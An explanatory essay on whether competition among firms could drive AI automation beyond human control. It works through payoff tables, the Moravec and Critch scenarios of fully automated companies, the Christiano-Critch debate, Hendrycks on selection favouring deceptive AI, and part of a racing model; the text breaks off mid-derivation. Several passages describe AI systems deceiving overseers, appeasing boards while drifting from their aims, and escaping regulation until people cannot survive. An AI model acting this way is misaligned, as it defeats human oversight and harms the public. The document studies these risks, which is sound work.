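# Competition among firms as a route to runaway AI: the arms-race argument and its assumptions

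## The argument and the seven premises it needs

The arms-race argument is that competition among firms could push automation with artificial intelligence (AI) beyond the point where people can control its results, even though nobody wants this to happen. These firms include both those that develop AI systems and those that buy them to run a warehouse, design an engine or set a price. Economists, AI researchers and AI companies have all put forward versions of the argument. Their versions differ a good deal on the final outcome.

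The argument runs roughly as follows. A firm that hands work to AI gets it done faster and more cheaply, and takes customers from firms that do not. Its rivals follow, because otherwise they shrink or close. Human checks take time, so firms that trim them outcompete firms that keep them, while any damage from a badly supervised system falls mostly on outsiders. No company can stop alone without losing business, the companies cannot agree to stop together, and no government stops them in time. Some of the automated work is AI research, which produces more capable systems that then do more of the research. The process ends with systems that nobody can correct or switch off, even though each step looked like a sensible business decision.

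*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the core of the competition argument: companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps so far behind that they could no longer compete. Oversight here means people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and to stop or correct it.

### Seven premises

The conclusion needs seven premises, and it needs them together.

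1. Automation pays: a firm that gives more management, design or research to AI gains on its rivals. Where AI does the work no better and no cheaper than staff, nobody has a reason to start.
2. Holding back is punished: a firm that declines to automate loses enough that it must follow or disappear. If cautious firms can live on smaller profits, or on customers who prefer them, automation remains a choice that a firm can refuse or reverse.
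3. Oversight is costly: human checks and safety work slow a firm enough that cutting them is an advantage. Otherwise firms would race with their checks in place, and the result would be fast automation under supervision.
4. The harm falls on others: the firm that takes the risk bears only part of the damage, or underestimates it. A firm that expected to pay the whole bill would hold back out of plain self-interest.
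5. Nothing stops the race: firms cannot agree to slow down, and governments do not make them in time. One enforceable rule that binds every competitor takes away the penalty for caution.
6. The process feeds itself: automated research produces more capable systems, which speed up research again. Without that loop, capability grows only as fast as people can do the research, and oversight has a chance of keeping up.
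7. The result is hard to control: the systems pursue aims nobody intended, and people cannot readily correct them or switch them off. A race to build obedient machines might still bring unemployment or shoddy products, but people could turn the machines off.

The claim that firms are punished for holding back needs its own argument, separate from the claim that automation pays, because AI can raise one firm's profits while the rest of the market carries on. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares a company without AI to a clothing maker that still uses hand looms among industrial ones, which assumes a cost gap too wide for customer loyalty to offset. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at the AI company OpenAI, are more careful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list what a firm can gain by being first: market share, customers who find it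 costly to switch, and an early hold on scarce hardware, data and talent. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from the leader's experience of the market and wait until the rules are clear. They concede that a race to cut safety becomes less likely where the first mover has little or no advantage.

The premise that oversight is costly can be true even if safety work improves a product. As Askell and colleagues point out, safety work only has to add less to the speed of development than the same money would add elsewhere. Some checking pays for itself, since customers will pay for a bookkeeping system that keeps accurate books. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. The arms-race argument is about the remaining checks, which protect people who are not customers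 or guard against a failure nobody has yet seen.

### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two firms sell the same service and use AI to run it. Each must decide whether to keep human oversight or drop it. The table gives one firm's profit in invented units, and the same figures apply to its rival.

| The firm's choice | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep oversight | 10 | 4 |
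| Drop oversight | 14 | 7 |
| Drop oversight and pay 5 for the expected damage | 9 | 2 |

The top two rows show what the firm earns. If the rival keeps its oversight, the firm earns 10 by keeping its own and 14 by dropping it. If the rival drops its oversight, the firm earns 4 by keeping its own and 7 by dropping it. Dropping is better in both cases, so the firm doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way. Both drop oversight and earn 7 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

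That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. A firm that restored its oversight alone would see its payoff fall from 7 to 4. The better outcome, in which each firm gets 10, is not an equilibrium because either firm can raise its payoff to 14 by changing its choice. A race to the bottom follows the same logic over time. Competitors lower a standard because others have lowered it or soon might, and they end at a level that none of them would have chosen. In the extreme case that Askell and colleagues describe, firms cut safety until winning barely benefits the winner.

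So far the table counts only profits. Now suppose that an unsupervised system has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that costs 500, an expected damage of 5. If outsiders bear that damage, it is an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who did not make it, and it does not affect the firm's profits. If the firm that drops oversight has to pay the 5, the third row replaces the second. A firm then earns more by keeping oversight than by dropping it, 10 against 9 if its rival keeps oversight and 4 against 2 if its rival drops it. The firms are as selfish as before and the technology is the same, but the race disappears because a firm that drops oversight now pays for the expected damage.

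The size of the charge matters too. A charge above 4 makes oversight the better choice whatever the rival does. A charge below 3 has no effect, and a charge of 3.5 leaves an equilibrium in which one firm drops oversight and the other keeps it. Full liability does not help if the firm underestimates the danger. A firm that puts the chance of the accident at one in five hundred expects a charge of 1, so it drops oversight.

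There are several reasons to think that AI firms would pay less than the full cost of the harm they cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incentives to invest in safety weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Askell and colleagues add that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it gives too little weight to the largest disasters in its plans. They also think that liability, regulation and market pressure keep drug makers, who also gain from speed, from all racing to the bottom on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophe, on the theory that insurers would then require minimum precautions.

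The two firms hurt each other as well as the public, but one harm can occur without the other. In a price war, every company would be better off if all held their prices, but the public benefits from the lower prices. Dropping oversight is worse than a price war because the public loses along with the firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these effects in a formal model, with one component for the contest between firms, one for the hazard they impose on others, and one for discounting, the lower weight a firm gives to later gains and losses.

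If the firms promised each other to keep oversight, each would still gain 4 by breaking its promise. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model in which automation leaves both workers and owners worse off, describes the same problem. Each firm does best by automating whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement enforces itself, and the paper concludes that a tax on automation is needed. Askell and colleagues are more hopeful. They name five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which correspond to numbers in the table: a high reward when both firms cooperate (10), a small gain from cheating (14), a tolerable outcome for a firm whose rival cheats (4) and a bad outcome when both cheat (7). The fifth condition is trust. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that AI companies begin with joint research on safety.

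A model with a single decision also leaves out firms' chance to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, they race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leading firm stops at some point until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, and easier if they also bear society's losses. Firms may therefore accept a risk that is too large for the public.

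### What firms automate, and what could run away

"Automation" here covers management (deciding who does what, what to buy and where to invest), design (working out a product, whether a machine part or a piece of software) and research (finding out what nobody knew before). Automating any of them can give a firm an edge and reduce human oversight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which management systems hire people through gig platforms and send them step-by-step orders by phone, and executives who try to bring back human oversight put their companies at a decisive disadvantage.

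Only AI research directly makes the next AI system more capable. Automating warehouse management or engine design does not, though the profits can pay for AI research. Design work on AI software or chips counts as AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines automated AI research and development, or R&D automation, as the use of AI systems to design, train or improve other AI systems. When a system helps to build a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates it with 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. Each copy would do more than thirty years of work in four months, at least if most of the time goes to thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

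"Runaway" means beyond human correction. It can describe one self-improving system that outgrows the people who built it, or a network of automated firms that no one can stop. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about the second case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise lists dependence on automation as a separate way to lose control from AI research that advances faster than its safeguards.

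This difference changes how much the argument depends on each premise. A self-improving system is impossible without the research loop. A network of firms relies on it less, because dependence on AI can also reinforce itself. Once AI-run companies set the pace of business, others need more AI to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could therefore lose their influence permanently without a sudden jump in AI capability. But a slow process gives governments years to act, which makes it much harder to defend the claim that nothing stops the race.

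### Races between states, and accidents without rivals

Companies and countries face different incentives in AI competition, though discussions often group them together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, does this in its definition of competitive dynamics. A government that fears defeat in war may accept dangers that no shareholder would, and no authority governs states the way a government governs the firms in its territory. States therefore matter to the arms-race argument as regulators and as a reason firms give for racing.

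An accident at one careless company is also a separate matter. During a code clean-up, researchers at OpenAI once flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model, and overnight it learned to produce hateful text. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses this example to show what a bug can do without pressure from competitors. Better engineering prevents that kind of failure, but it does little about risks that arise from the incentives around a technology, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call structural and distinguish from accidents and misuse in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. A single event can have both causes, but an accident counts in favour of the arms-race argument only if it would have been less likely without rivals.

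### What each case can test

Nine cases bear on the premises. Hans Moravec in 1993 and Critch in 2021 told stories of fully automated companies, which test whether the premises fit together into one coherent course of events. A mathematical model of teams racing to be the first to build AI shows when they cut safety to gain speed. High-speed trading and civil aviation both automated under competition, so comparing them bears on who pays for harm and whether anyone can halt a race.

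When companies replace staff with AI because their rivals have done so, the outcomes test whether automation is profitable and whether companies that hold back suffer for it. Experiments with AI systems that run competing businesses show what such systems do when their task is to win. The work AI does at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic bears on whether AI research already produces AI that advances the research further. The AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 bear on how hard the resulting systems are to control. Written safety promises that depend on what rivals do, and the slowdowns of the second half of 2026, test whether firms can hold back together or whether nothing stops the race. Much of the evidence in these last cases comes from the companies themselves, and a company that attributes its speed to its competitors has an interest in being believed.

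## Two scenarios of fully automated companies: Moravec in 1993 and Critch in 2021

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993) expected machines more intelligent than people within thirty years and thought that, if they were possible at all, nobody could prevent them. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage, in business, war and even art, that forbidding it only lets someone else get there first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

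The claim combines three premises of the arms-race argument: automation brings an advantage, those who hold back lose out, and nothing stops the race. It is most convincing about partial bans, because a ban that binds everyone leaves no "someone else". Vinge gives no separate argument that governments could not enforce a universal ban, but infers this from the size of the advantage.

He also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so people in competition would favour the more dangerous model. This applies the premise that oversight is a competitive disadvantage to the design of the machine itself. Three months later the roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, described an economy in which competition has removed people from companies altogether, but the built-in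 rules still hold.

### Moravec's companies without people

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec expected general-purpose robots to develop in four generations of about ten years each. First-generation robots, due between 2000 and 2010, would have the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. Fourth-generation robots, due between 2030 and 2040, would reason like people, accept an instruction as broad as "earn a living", and design their own successors.

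Moravec wrote in 1993 that technology and global competition were already "gradually depopulating businesses", as flexible machines displaced factory workers and networked computers displaced clerks, secretaries and managers. Smarter computers would later take over policy making, public relations, law, engineering and research, while robots replaced technicians, janitors, drivers and construction crews. Because a smaller staff needs less catering and cleaning, each round of automation would also eliminate support jobs. The first fully automated companies would grow out of existing firms in ordinary industrial districts, then move to cheaper places that people find too hot, too poisonous or too remote.

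If companies staffed by robots sell to people but pay no wages, money collects in the companies and their customers run out of it. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can buy. Shareholders would still receive dividends, but Moravec doubted that a majority of voters would tolerate a small class of hereditary owners. He expected voters to tax the automated industries and pay out the proceeds as a pension, with a retirement age that gradually falls towards birth.

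All this depends on people keeping control of companies more intelligent than they are. Moravec began with the law, under which a corporation can own property and make contracts but has no right to life. Competitors can put it out of business, and a court can fine, restrict or dissolve it even if it has no humans to punish. Human voters would set its taxes, which would be its largest expense, since Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote. Its income would come mostly from human customers with plenty of choice.

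Moravec's main safeguard was in the software that would run the company. Powerful modules for reasoning and simulation would predict the results of each plan, and much simpler modules would score those results as desirable or undesirable. People would write the law into the simple modules, perhaps the whole body of company law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weights to settle conflicts between them. Such a company would have no desire to cheat, but it might still find creative interpretations of the rules, so Moravec allowed for a period of tuning to make sure that their intended spirit prevailed.

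Accident or malice could still produce a rogue company, so the built-in law would include "police" clauses, under which law-abiding companies would jointly withhold services from the rogue or use force against it. Antitrust provisions would limit collusion and make a company that grew too large split into competing ones.

In Moravec's scenario, competition drives companies to replace their people, but it is also part of the safeguard. The police clauses work only while each company is weaker than all the others combined, and having many firms in the market maintains that balance. Companies that must win their customers again every year also have a reason to care what those customers want.

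This design answers part of Vinge's objection. If every company carries the same rules, none falls behind a rival by obeying them, just as a charge for expected damage ended the race between the two firms in the worked example. But if Vinge is right that the rules make a machine less able, an outlaw company would be the most capable in the market, and the others would have to outnumber it to defeat it. The plan also requires someone to write company law that a superhuman planner cannot get around, which Moravec treats as a matter of adjustment.

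He expected people to lose control in some ways. Companies competing for customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". This weakens his own case, because customers are supposed to be one of the checks on the companies. The steering is also a harm that buyers may never notice, in which case they cannot punish it by going elsewhere.

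Moravec expected the safeguards to fail beyond Earth, again because of competition. Companies need huge research projects to beat their rivals, but large and dangerous facilities on Earth attract high taxes, so the research moves into space. When a parent company fails, its research division is left with no customers and no taxes to pay. The division rarely meets a situation to which its built-in laws apply, and those laws lose their force as it redesigns itself without direction from voters. A division that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to become their raw material, and he thought the same fate might be routine for people who leave Earth too late. Like the arms-race argument, Moravec's scenario includes vigorous automated research and the loss of human control, but he places both in space and extends the police clauses into a planetary defence.

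The prospect did not trouble Moravec much. According to *Robots* (1999), an article in The Futurist about his later book, he expected people to own the robot corporations "only nominally" and regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and heirs. Someone who objects to machines succeeding humanity will judge the same scenario more harshly.

### Critch's production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described nearly the same kind of economy in a scenario that ends with human extinction. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that can run without anything from outside. A "multipolar" world has many powerful actors rather than a single dominant one.

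In one version, automation starts with management. Technology companies sell competing "management assistants", programs that study a firm's cash flow, work processes, messages and personal relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that do not use it heavily begin to fall behind.

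The most automated firms can now negotiate faster than anyone else, so they increasingly deal with each other. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities form their own small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One of these companies develops an "engineer assistant" whose tasks include improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies replace all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

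The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace payments for an audit. The companies' goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to make a legal case against them where antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time the public agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer need to please anybody, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

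Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineering is automated first. Coding assistants replace engineers and sometimes chief technology officers, firms use them to build automated negotiators, and a company in the web later develops the management software. The jobs are automated in a different order, but the web still forms. In another version, some banks automate and keep the companies as customers, and regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. People appeal to governments to shut the web down, but governments find that they could do so only through a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

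A fast version takes a little over a year. On day 30 there are five automated organisations brokering deals in a new digital currency, and by day 60 there are dozens. Many start their own AI research to become better bargainers, and some run news sites that favour them. By the end of the first year, one of them is building 100,000 free houses a day, and most people are delighted. This version relies heavily on the premise that the process is self-reinforcing, whereas the slower ones need only software that gets better at running companies.

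Critch calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to run its course whichever participants carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone may be walking in front. It can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan than by persuading that person alone.

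Critch compares the competitive pressure to produce in the production web to a control loop, a mechanism that pushes a system back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If a court closes the company that sells the best management assistant, its customers still have automated rivals, so they buy from the next supplier. If a company makes sure that its AI looks after human interests and accepts slower decisions in return, faster companies take its business. Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough, because the remaining companies would still face the same payoffs. He counts the race to the bottom on safety standards among AI developers, for which a mathematical model already existed, as the same type of process.

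Critch still sees value in making individual systems averse to the marginalisation of people, and in lowering competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", although he admits that nobody has worked out what that level is. He also doesn't consider all such processes bad. A market in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI might protect society with the same persistence.

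The claim of robustness assumes that someone can replace whoever drops out. That is a fair assumption in a market with hundreds of suppliers, but if only three companies can build the most capable systems, removing one may slow everything down for years. The competitive pressure may also be weaker than in the story. A reviewer who admired the essay pointed out, on the forum where it appeared, that in nearly every version a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient option. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. The reviewer expected that more detailed scenarios could deal with most of these factors, but Critch's versions do not.

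### Where does the harm enter?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments under the essay. Alignment, as he later defined it on the podcast AXRP (2021), means that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants. If every company in the production web had such a system serving its shareholders, the companies would still automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as they could. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start to use its resources against its owners' interests.

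Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest a lot, but in Christiano's view it does not explain what happens to the proceeds. A factory can expand as fast as its rivals for decades and still hand its wealth to its shareholders when they ask. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned company would put as much effort into securing them as it puts into its electricity supply. If the whole network were heading for disaster, he would expect an aligned chief executive to tell the board. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story come to harm people because their AI systems are misaligned. On this view, the arms-race argument depends mainly on the premise that the result is hard to control.

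Critch answered that companies with no purpose beyond growth would outcompete those that spend something on human ends. Christiano thought this effect was far too slow to matter. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99% and a more generous one reinvests 95%. He wrote that the generous saver's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Whether the figure is right depends on the model. Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return on wealth and reinvests a fixed fraction of that income. Wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. When the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the generous saver's share has changed by the factor

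*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so the saver keeps 69% of the original share. If people instead spend 5% or 1% of their entire wealth, not just their income, in each round of investment, the share is multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, per round and halves after about 17 rounds. To grow 10,000-fold in that time, the economy has to expand by roughly 72% per round. The simpler model supports Christiano's conclusion more strongly than his own figure does.

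The savings rate matters much more than the choice between these models. Christiano noted that the world now saves only about 25% of its income. In the model based on income, a group that kept saving 25% while everyone else saved 99% would end up ten times richer than at the start, but with about a thousandth of its original share. Such a group might live very comfortably and have almost no say in how the economy runs. Christiano's argument therefore depends on people reinvesting nearly all their income, which they could do without hardship only once they are much richer. After a fifteenfold rise in income, spending 5% buys as much as spending 75% did before. He added that taxes normally move far more than this from high savers to low savers, as Moravec's pension would.

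Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls accumulate: 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct but applies only if nobody corrects the errors. His account of how companies stop correcting them is more persuasive. In it, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board goes ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Each board wants the others to stop, but they have no agreement, and antitrust law is one obstacle to making one.

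Christiano regarded a system that keeps its board content while drifting further from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. If the system takes people's resources and does not return them on request, he thought the solution was to build a better system. He did not expect the market to guarantee one, because customers will often be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that performs well and passes the best audits people can carry out. He and Critch agreed about the danger more than their different terms suggest, but they disagreed about which research would reduce it. Christiano favoured work on making each system do what its user wants, while Critch favoured work on bargaining and cooperation between companies.

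Another participant in the exchange suggested that they differed over the cost of those meetings with the board. If a small team can check an automated company in a few days, and boards drop the check only because rivals have, then competition is the problem, and a rule requiring every company to check would fix it. If a check takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, such a rule would not help much, and the problem is that nobody knows how to build a system that stays on course. This can be measured, at least for present systems, and some early experiments have put AI systems in charge of small shops to see how far they drift.

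Another commenter doubted that the race was unstoppable, arguing that the leading powers are few and can coerce the companies in their territory, and that honest AI advisers would warn their governments that extinction was coming. The commenter thought competition matters because it gives badly aligned systems more freedom to act, and that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and at most a 3% chance from a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years.

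Christiano also asked for one concrete case in which the production-minded parts of rival economies cooperate better than the economies themselves. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, then proposed to collect the points of confusion in a later post. The production web therefore still lacks a convincing explanation of how perfectly aligned companies would lead to disaster. Disaster through skipped board meetings is plausible, but only if the systems go astray when nobody is checking them.

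### An economy that sells to itself

Critch credited part of the idea to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each replacement raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm then buys the company, whose batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, though no human wants anything it makes.

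Such a loop could consist of just two companies, one that uses steel to make mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, the two can expand together without a human customer.

Alexander himself doubted that this would happen often. The earliest companies must sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so a loop without people could arise only by accident or if somebody paid for it. The chain of ownership should likewise lead back to human investors. But he thought that if a hundred layers of companies lie between a mine and the final consumer, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the layer it serves, the mine's aims may end up far from anything a person wants. Critch makes the same point with his multiplication of 0.9999.

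In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), the economist Robert Murphy rejected even the loop, arguing that the example assumes the iron ore belongs to nobody or to one of the two companies. He argued that if people own the ore, robots cannot multiply without their consent, and that if robots spread through unowned space, the solution is to assign property rights there. When a commenter asked what would stop efficient machines from buying the land and the ore, Murphy replied that an owner who frees robots to pursue their own projects has made a human choice, so humans have not lost control of the economy by accident. He also said that a machine that ignores property rights, goes mad and kills everyone is a different problem from an ascended economy.

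Murphy's reply refutes the claim that ordinary trade alone would push people out against their will. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that owners voluntarily sell their assets one by one until people as a group have little left to bargain with. Murphy also assumes that courts can enforce property rights against a company much cleverer than they are. Alexander thought they could not. His example is a taxi app that runs on a digital currency and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep working as long as drivers and passengers used it. He also expected a superintelligent company whose goal is profit to find a loophole in every prohibition lawmakers imposed on it. He did not predict this future, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could form.

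### Selection without anyone's intention

Alexander's and Critch's arguments both depend on companies' aims drifting away from human aims. Dan Hendrycks, of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, proposed a mechanism that requires neither accident nor malice. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection works on any systems that vary and compete, including non-living ones. Hendrycks predicts that companies and armed forces will keep and copy the AI systems that do best under competition. Because selfish animal species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, he expects the successful AI systems to be those that take over human roles, deceive and gain power.

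"Selfish" has a technical sense here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws on the same argument, counts a system as selfish if it spreads to people's detriment, even if it has no concept of a person. A program that automates a task and leaves many people without work is selfish in this sense. So is one that helps engineers build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then lose some control over what happens inside those systems.

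This fills part of the gap that Christiano found. Companies that put growth before people can become common even if no shareholder wants them to, as long as they expand and others copy them. But the result depends on who selects. Over centuries, farmers made cattle tamer by not breeding from the animals they could see were dangerous. Businesses will likewise discard AI systems that visibly cheat them, but not systems whose faults they cannot see or that harm someone else. Selection therefore makes matters worse where oversight is already weak and harm falls on outsiders.

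Moravec had also expected natural selection to determine which machines survive, but he drew a more optimistic conclusion. He argued that beings that live very long and remember billions of past dealings have good reason to protect their reputations, so trustworthy machines would find partners far more easily than cheats. That helps other machines with something to trade, but it doesn't protect people who have nothing the machines want. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as fixed. He suggests designing the motives of AI systems carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

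### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

The latest major version of the idea extends it beyond companies. Earlier research examined AI's influence on one social system at a time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over several of the central systems together if present trends and incentives continue, even without any AI system turning hostile. They argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Because the cause is so widespread, they do not expect a single technical fix to be enough and call for better data, regulation and international coordination.

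*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models this scenario as a chain of causes. More capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the protection has to come late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

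Moravec's pension is one such measure. It would break the chain of events by keeping people from running out of money, but it would not restore their influence. A government that lives on taxes from automated companies instead of wages has to keep those companies, rather than keep its workers reasonably willing. People on a generous pension would still have the vote, which Moravec called one of the very few advantages they would retain.

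*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. This assumes a lot, because companies whose customers have lost their incomes have less money to spend on the next generation of machines, and people who are losing their livelihoods may strike, sabotage data centres or vote for a ban well before they become powerless. A gradual scenario has to explain why none of this interrupts it. Critch's explanation is that the goods are cheap and most people are pleased for most of the story, which fits poorly with a causal chain that includes mass poverty.

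### Whether the law keeps up

Moravec and Critch agree that competition can remove people from companies, that automated companies will do research, and that this will make them wealthy and very capable. They disagree about the law, most clearly about what happens when companies move to places that demand less of them, as both expect. In Moravec's account, communities that tax too heavily drive companies away, lose the revenue and learn to demand less. In Critch's version with adaptable banks, these moves ruin supervision because countries relax their rules to keep the companies.

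The outcomes differ because Moravec's companies have the law built into them, so one that moves abroad pays less tax but behaves as before. Critch's companies are subject only to the rules that apply where they operate, so moving can also free them from those rules. Moravec's arrangement is still vulnerable, because a country could gain by registering companies without the built-in law, for the same reason that it gains from low taxes. Under his police clauses, every such company would have to be treated as an outlaw everywhere from the start.

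Antitrust law also has opposite effects in the two accounts. Moravec relies on it to keep companies numerous and to split any that grow too large. In Critch's story it offers no protection, because it targets harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods. In Critch's reply to Christiano, it hinders a remedy by discouraging the boards from agreeing to slow down together.

Much depends on when regulation begins. Moravec's law has to be in the software while people still write it and can still test whether it works, and every important company has to adopt it before any of them is powerful enough to refuse. Critch's regulators start later, when companies already run on software that nobody fully understands. They fail even in the version where they receive detailed reports, because no country wants to be stricter than the others. Moravec's companies escape human law only after they have left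 Earth, whereas Critch's escape it without moving their factories, once people cannot live without their products.

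## A mathematical model of teams racing to build AI first

In Critch's story, companies loosen their oversight because their rivals do, but we can't work out from a story how far they will go. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked this out for a simplified race in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI system and each can speed up by dropping precautions. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published the model as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Economists who model competition between AI companies still use it as a reference point.

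### The rules of the race

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c* that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its system then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without hating each other, because *e* is 1 if the winner takes the whole market and the losers get nothing. If coming second still brings in half the value of winning, *e* is 0.5.

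The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 2, the best possible team's lead over the worst is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. When μ is close to 0, all teams are about equally able, precautions decide the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

### Teams that know nothing about their strength

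Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew their staff and budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ. Each time it wins in place of an equally careful rival, it expects *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*), a gain of *es*. The cut is therefore worth *es*ε/μ. It costs ε/*n*, the added chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway. In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

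*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1 and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.005 from winning more often and lose 0.005 from causing more disasters. With five teams, the same cut still gains 0.005 but loses only 0.002, because a team now wins one race in five. The teams keep cutting until *s* is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Each still wins one race in five, as it would have if all had stayed completely safe, but its expected payoff is 0.08 instead of 0.2. This is the same trap as in the payoff table for two firms, except that the teams choose a level of safety instead of making a yes-or-no choice.

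### Teams that know more

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', weak teams have the most reason to gamble. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its own recklessness. Stronger teams choose more safety, which squeezes the scores together. If safety rises by *s*′ for each unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − *s*′, and a cut of ε overtakes every rival whose capability is less than ε/(1 − *s*′) higher. Setting gain equal to cost now gives

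*es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′),

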